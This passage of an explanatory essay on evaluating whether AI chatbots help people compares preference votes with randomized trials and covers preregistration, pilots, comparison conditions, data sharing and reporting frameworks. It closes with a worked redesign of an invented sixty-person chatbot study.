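The main argument for votes is that they are cheap and cover what people really ask. By October 2024, Arena had collected more than two million votes on questions its visitors chose. The experiment with plans cost about $4,000 and was limited to questions with a known answer. Nobody could run a controlled trial on every kind of request.

Preferences also matter in their own right. Balepur and colleagues warn that optimizing only for measured helpfulness could become paternalistic. An assistant that people dislike may not help them, because they won't use it. Suppose one assistant adds two correct answers per ten questions but only 30% of people would use it, while another adds one and 80% would use it. Averaged over everyone, the first adds 0.6 correct answers per ten questions and the second adds 0.8.

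For matters of taste, preference is the right measure. If a company claims that people prefer its chatbot's poems or the tone of its emails, a well-run vote among the intended users is direct evidence. The answers still have to appear on screen in the same way, as compar:IA's experience shows.

Votes also help weed out answers with obvious faults, such as a reply in the wrong language. In the experiment with plans, the researchers had already checked the plans' quality, so raters faced harder choices than they often would. The attention checks included pairs in which one plan was clearly wrong, and only seven people failed the checks.

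Votes are weaker evidence that people will keep using a system. On compar:IA, slower answers didn't measurably lose votes as long as the text appeared gradually. But each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. A vote between two slow answers can't show this effect, so a company that wants to know whether people come back should count how many return.

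People's preference for a system is not adequate evidence that it makes them faster, more accurate or better at learning, because each of these can improve while approval stays the same or falls. Preference is least adequate as evidence about safety, and about advice when the most useful reply may be unwelcome. In those cases, the system with the most votes may be the more harmful one.

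## What should a study do before it claims that an AI system helps?

Researchers should set up most safeguards before anyone takes part. After collecting the data, they can't add a control group, recover a chatbot version that the company has replaced, or prove which analysis they had planned.

### Writing the claim first

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for the claim researchers hope to make. It covers the people and their task, the AI system they could use, the comparison, the change in a named outcome with its uncertainty interval, and the length of the study. It ends with the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. "AI helps doctors" doesn't fit the template because it leaves out which doctors, which AI system and what the doctors do better.

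The template works best with one main outcome. If a chatbot makes people faster but less accurate, a team that hasn't chosen between speed and accuracy can report whichever improved. The framework also allows a combined score if researchers fix the weights beforehand, and it recommends checking both groups for harms such as over-reliance. None of this costs much money, but the team can no longer build its paper around a surprising result that it finds later.

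Researchers should also decide which results would count against the claim. Under STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for tests of dangerous capabilities, AI developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Similarly, a team testing whether a chatbot helps could decide that it has failed if the whole confidence interval for its benefit lies below the smallest worthwhile gain.

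The choice of comparison condition needs as much thought as the AI system. A chatbot may look very useful compared with pen and paper but barely useful compared with a search engine. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested standard comparison conditions for common settings, such as academic research, so that readers can compare studies.

### Participants, pilots and simulated people

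A study should recruit participants who fit its claim. If the claim is that a tool helps nurses, the researchers need nurses, or evidence that crowdworkers respond to the tool in the same way. Professionals cost more and take longer to find, so a team with little money may do better to narrow its claim than to recruit the wrong people.

Before assigning people to groups, researchers should measure their skill and their experience with AI. If half of sixty participants use chatbots every day, randomly splitting the sixty into two equal groups has about a 20% chance of putting at least 18 of the 30 daily users in the same group. For studies of fewer than 500 people, the framework recommends randomizing separately within each level of experience, so that the groups have a similar mix. This takes a few extra questions, which should come at the start because using the chatbot could change the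 answers. Pay can also affect how hard people think, and Kaur and colleagues provide a template for recording what a study paid and why.

A pilot, or small trial run, shows whether the instructions make sense, how long the task takes and whether the software works. It can also reveal that a task is too easy. If people average 9.5 correct answers out of 10 without help, a chatbot can raise that average by at most 0.5.

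*The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 171 papers and found that many left out basic details of their pilots, such as the number of workers and their pay. Without those details, a team repeating the study can't tell what the original researchers tried and dropped. Pilots can also leave workers underpaid, since researchers often set pay too low for a new task and seldom make up the difference with a bonus.

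A study shouldn't use a pilot to estimate the benefit. With twenty people in the invented chatbot study, the standard error would be about 0.9 questions, nearly as large as the gain the team hoped to find.

LLMs can stand in for people in the earliest trial runs. Researchers can use the tool by Liu and colleagues to send simulated participants through the whole procedure and run the planned analysis on their answers. This can expose a missing condition or a broken analysis script before the team pays anyone. Paskov and colleagues add that AI agents could reveal unintended shortcuts in complicated tasks.

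Simulated participants can't show how much an AI system helps people. Their answers depend on the underlying model, the character researchers give it and even the order of the options. A more basic problem for AI assistance studies is that an LLM playing a control participant already has a chatbot's knowledge, so it can't show how a person would do without a chatbot.

### A plan that others can check

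Next, the team should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter to a decision, and decide when to stop collecting data. A team that tests its results after each fifth of the sample, and stops as soon as P falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. A fixed stopping point may mean paying for more data after the answer looks clear. The team can reduce that cost by planning a few early tests with stricter cut-offs.

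Preregistration puts these decisions on the public record. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports that one registry, OSF, hosts more than 100,000 public registrations. It also cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. This may be because preregistration stops researchers from picking a flattering analysis, or because more careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

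A detailed analysis plan seems to matter more than preregistration itself. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals. They found that many preregistrations lacked a plan detailed enough to constrain the researchers. In an earlier version of the paper, they report no meaningful difference between preregistered studies and the rest, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result).

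A complete plan names the outcome, the statistical test, which participants to exclude and how to handle dropouts. "We will compare the groups' performance" leaves room for many analyses, which can give different answers. The SCORE program had independent analysts test the same question on the same data for 100 papers, with at least five analysts per paper. According to the Center for Open Science, only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, although 74% reached the same conclusion. A fixed plan stops researchers from choosing among such results after seeing them. The planned analysis may still be the wrong one, so researchers should also report a few sensible alternatives.

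A registered plan also does little good if nobody reads it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from several fields that found researchers commonly departed from their registered plans, often without disclosing it. In a 2013 survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The RegCheck tool uses an LLM to compare a registration with the finished paper on points the user chooses, and it shows the passages behind each judgment. Its developers are still evaluating it, so reviewers should read those passages themselves.

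Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that preregistration doesn't help readers judge how severe a test is if researchers may depart from the plan, even when readers have read it. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. If a team would have switched to another analysis had the data looked different, the plan doesn't show how often a false claim would have passed.

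A study labeled "preregistered" may still have changed its planned analysis, so the label alone is not enough reason to trust it. Reporting the planned analysis next to the revised one partly addresses this problem. If a chatbot's benefit appears only in the revised analysis, readers can see how much the result depends on the change.

### Keeping the conditions fixed

Besides using one fixed model version, researchers need to record the hidden instructions, settings, safety filters and available tools, and they should save the conversations. Otherwise, another team could use a model with the same name and unknowingly test a different system. These records are easy to keep when researchers connect their own software to the model, but much harder with a consumer app, whose settings they can't see.

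The control group's screen should match the AI group's as closely as possible. If the chatbot group also gets a neater page and a box for notes, some of the benefit may come from those. The framework suggests giving the control group the same layout with the AI features turned off, which takes some extra programming. But if a company wants to know whether to replace its help pages with a chatbot, the existing help pages are the better comparison.

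Researchers should monitor AI use in both groups. Logs, paste detection and screen recordings each detect only some of it. In the framework's example definition, participants followed their instructions if they used the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still compare the groups as randomly assigned, with actual use as a secondary analysis. Monitoring also reduces participants' privacy, so researchers need consent to record screens and should report how many people refuse.

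Human graders shouldn't know which group an answer came from, since a grader who expects AI to help may score AI-assisted answers more generously. Hiding the group takes little effort, although graders may still recognize AI-written text by its style. Having a second person grade every answer doubles the grading work but shows whether the scores depend on the grader.

The paper should report how many people in each group started, dropped out and entered the analysis, and give the result with and without exclusions. If the team excludes many more people from one group than the other, readers need the numbers and the reasons to judge whether the groups are still comparable. Reporting them takes a paragraph and a diagram, though it may cast doubt on an impressive result.

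### Sharing the study and repeating it

The framework describes four levels of openness. At the first, researchers state what they did. At the second, they make their data, code and materials available. At the third, someone independent confirms that the files are complete and the code runs. At the fourth, other teams rerun the analysis, try different analyses or collect new data. A study that has passed more of these checks can support a stronger claim.

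There is reasonable evidence that sharing data and code makes results easier to reproduce. SCORE reproduced, at least approximately, 91% of papers that came with data and code, compared with 38% of those whose datasets it had to rebuild. The Center for Open Science also reports that reproducibility rates were higher in economics and political science, where more data were available, than in other fields. The framework cites the same research to support its statement that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results. But no one randomly assigned journals or authors to share, so those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

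Sharing doesn't prevent mistakes, either, but it lets other people find them. The framework cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields with sharing requirements contained non-trivial coding errors.

Preparing files that strangers can use may take days, and someone has to remove names and medical details from the chatbot conversations. Some tasks are too dangerous to publish, such as those that test whether AI helps people make a biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive details like these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing its statement.

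Before making a general claim, the team should also repeat the study in a second participant pool. If the AI has no effect, the chance of two significant results in the same direction is about one in 800. But if the effect is real and each study has 80% power, both will be significant only 64% of the time. The team should therefore plan to compare and combine the two estimates rather than require both to be significant. A repeat roughly doubles the cost of participants but needs little new design work.

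Shared software can make it easier for other teams to repeat a study. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform on which a single file specifies the pages, the random assignment, the AI model and its prompts. Another laboratory can inspect the file, change the group size and run the study. Older platforms such as oTree and Empirica also run live experiments, but they spread the design over several files of program code.

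Ju and Aral have used Pairit in experiments with 2,234 people who worked on advertising campaigns and 2,500 who negotiated with AI assistance. They also co-founded the company that maintains it. Outside laboratories are only beginning to get access, so there is little evidence yet of how well they can repeat one another's studies with it. The file can specify an AI model, but that model may later become unavailable, and an error in a popular file would spread to every study that copied it.

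Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also want shared libraries of tasks, which would save each team from writing its own. But such libraries could lead researchers to study whatever is easy to measure.

### Which guidance to follow

Researchers can choose from several sets of guidance for different kinds of study. The 2026 framework has 33 guidelines for randomized trials of how AI affects people. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting clinical trials. For studies in which people rate computer-written text, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long form with five sections.

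| Guidance | Made for | Covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 framework | Randomized trials of AI's effect on people | Planning, running and reporting | Nobody has tested whether it improves studies |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI | Reporting | Assumes a medical setting and an AI system that doesn't change |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks | Reporting | Gives only preliminary advice on trials with people |
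| Datasheet (Belz and Thomson) | Human ratings of computer-written text | Planning and reporting | Ratings can't show that people do better with AI |

A hospital testing a diagnostic assistant could use CONSORT-AI for its report and the framework for the parts that CONSORT-AI covers less well, such as contamination of the control group. For a preference evaluation, the datasheet fits better. Its questions include how the researchers selected the answers and whether they did a power analysis. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the study as part of preregistration. They accept that this takes time, especially at first, but believe the benefits far outweigh the effort. The laboratories that reran published ratings used the datasheet to check that each rerun matched the original study.

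McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only how developers report their tests, so a report could meet every item and still describe a poorly designed test.

The case for the framework rests on the separate practices it combines, many of which have a long record in medicine and psychology. According to the framework, nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research. A direct test would require giving the guidelines to a randomly chosen half of a large group of teams and then repeating all the teams' studies, which would be slow and expensive.

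The framework also argues against a reduced version, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. A perfect analysis plan can't fix a study that measured the wrong thing, for example. But a small team that can't follow all 33 guidelines can still support a narrow claim, and some of the most useful steps, such as writing a detailed plan and recording the model version, take very little effort.

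### The sixty-person study, rebuilt

In the invented study, thirty crowdworkers with a chatbot answered about one more question in ten correctly than thirty without one. A sounder version would start with a clearer purpose, such as testing whether a particular chatbot helps US adults with everyday consumer problems like whether a shop must refund a faulty kettle. The control group would use a web search without AI summaries. The main outcome would be the number of correct answers out of ten, and the team would set half a question as the smallest gain worth having.

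The team writes 200 questions, asks two lawyers to check the answers, and gives each participant ten at random. Everyone first answers five practice questions without help, so that the team can adjust for ability in its analysis. After a pilot with 40 people, the team rewrites a dozen unclear questions and registers its plan.

Half a question is 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% power at the framework's strict 0.5% significance level requires about 426 people per group. If practice scores correlate at 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts this to about 320. The team still recruits 600 per group, because other things will make the estimate less precise. Suppose the chatbot's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 5% of participants drop out, 90% of the chatbot group use the chatbot, and 5% of the control group secretly use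 one. If using the chatbot adds half a question, the study then has about 73% power at the 0.5% level and about 93% at the usual 5% level.

At $12 an hour, 1,200 half-hour sessions cost $7,200 before platform fees, compared with $360 for the original sixty people. Repeating the study in a second pool costs another $7,200. If the lawyers each need five minutes per question, they will spend about 33 hours in total, which could add several thousand dollars.

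Suppose the chatbot group gets 0.7 more questions right (interval 0.46 to 0.94), and the gain is 0.6 (interval 0.36 to 0.84) in the repeat with another company's panel. The team also gives all 200 questions to the chatbot alone, which costs almost nothing. The chatbot gets 85% right, or 8.5 out of ten, whereas the people using it average 6.3.

The original design can support only a tentative claim, and even the rebuilt one has limits:

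- The original study supports this: "Sixty crowdworkers took part, and those with the chatbot answered about one more question in ten correctly. The data are also compatible with no benefit, so a larger study should test this."
- The rebuilt study supports this: "For US adults on two online panels, access to this version of the chatbot for half an hour raised scores on consumer questions by about 0.6 to 0.7 out of ten, compared with a web search."
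- Neither study supports this: "Chatbots help people solve their consumer problems."

The rebuilt study shows a benefit, but both intervals extend slightly below the half-question gain the team wanted. It does not support a claim that people and the chatbot work best together, since the chatbot did much better alone. To support the broadest claim, researchers would need to test several chatbots with people who have real disputes, including people who never join online panels, and record whether they get their money back.

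### Can a good study keep up with the models?

Designing a trial from scratch can take longer than a model stays current, and developers and regulators may need an answer sooner still.

But the team can do most of the work before the new model exists, including writing the questions, obtaining ethics approval, building the software and preparing the analysis. Only the data collection and a final check then remain, and an online platform can supply 1,200 people in days. The team can reuse the study for later models, though each needs new participants. The team should keep some questions private, because future models may be trained on the published ones. An independent body can hold the private questions so that others can still check them.

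Other parts of a study can't go much faster. Measuring the effects of six months' use takes at least six months, a three-day laboratory procedure still takes three days, and surgeons don't become easier to recruit when a new model comes out.

How long a finding remains valid depends partly on what caused the result. The measured size of a benefit probably goes out of date quickly. If a chatbot failed to help because it was often wrong, the result may not apply to a more accurate successor. Findings about how people use AI may last longer. Bean and colleagues found that people using chatbots identified far fewer medical conditions than the same chatbots did alone, so a more accurate model might not have fixed the problem. Students who can copy solutions from a newer model may also still learn less from practice, though researchers should check this with current models.

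Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy decisions on several studies with different designs. For example, a school choosing a tutoring chatbot could combine a quick trial of the current version with a year-long study of an older one. The quick trial would estimate how much the current version improves students' work while they use it, and the longer study would show whether students who used the older version had learned more by the end of the year.
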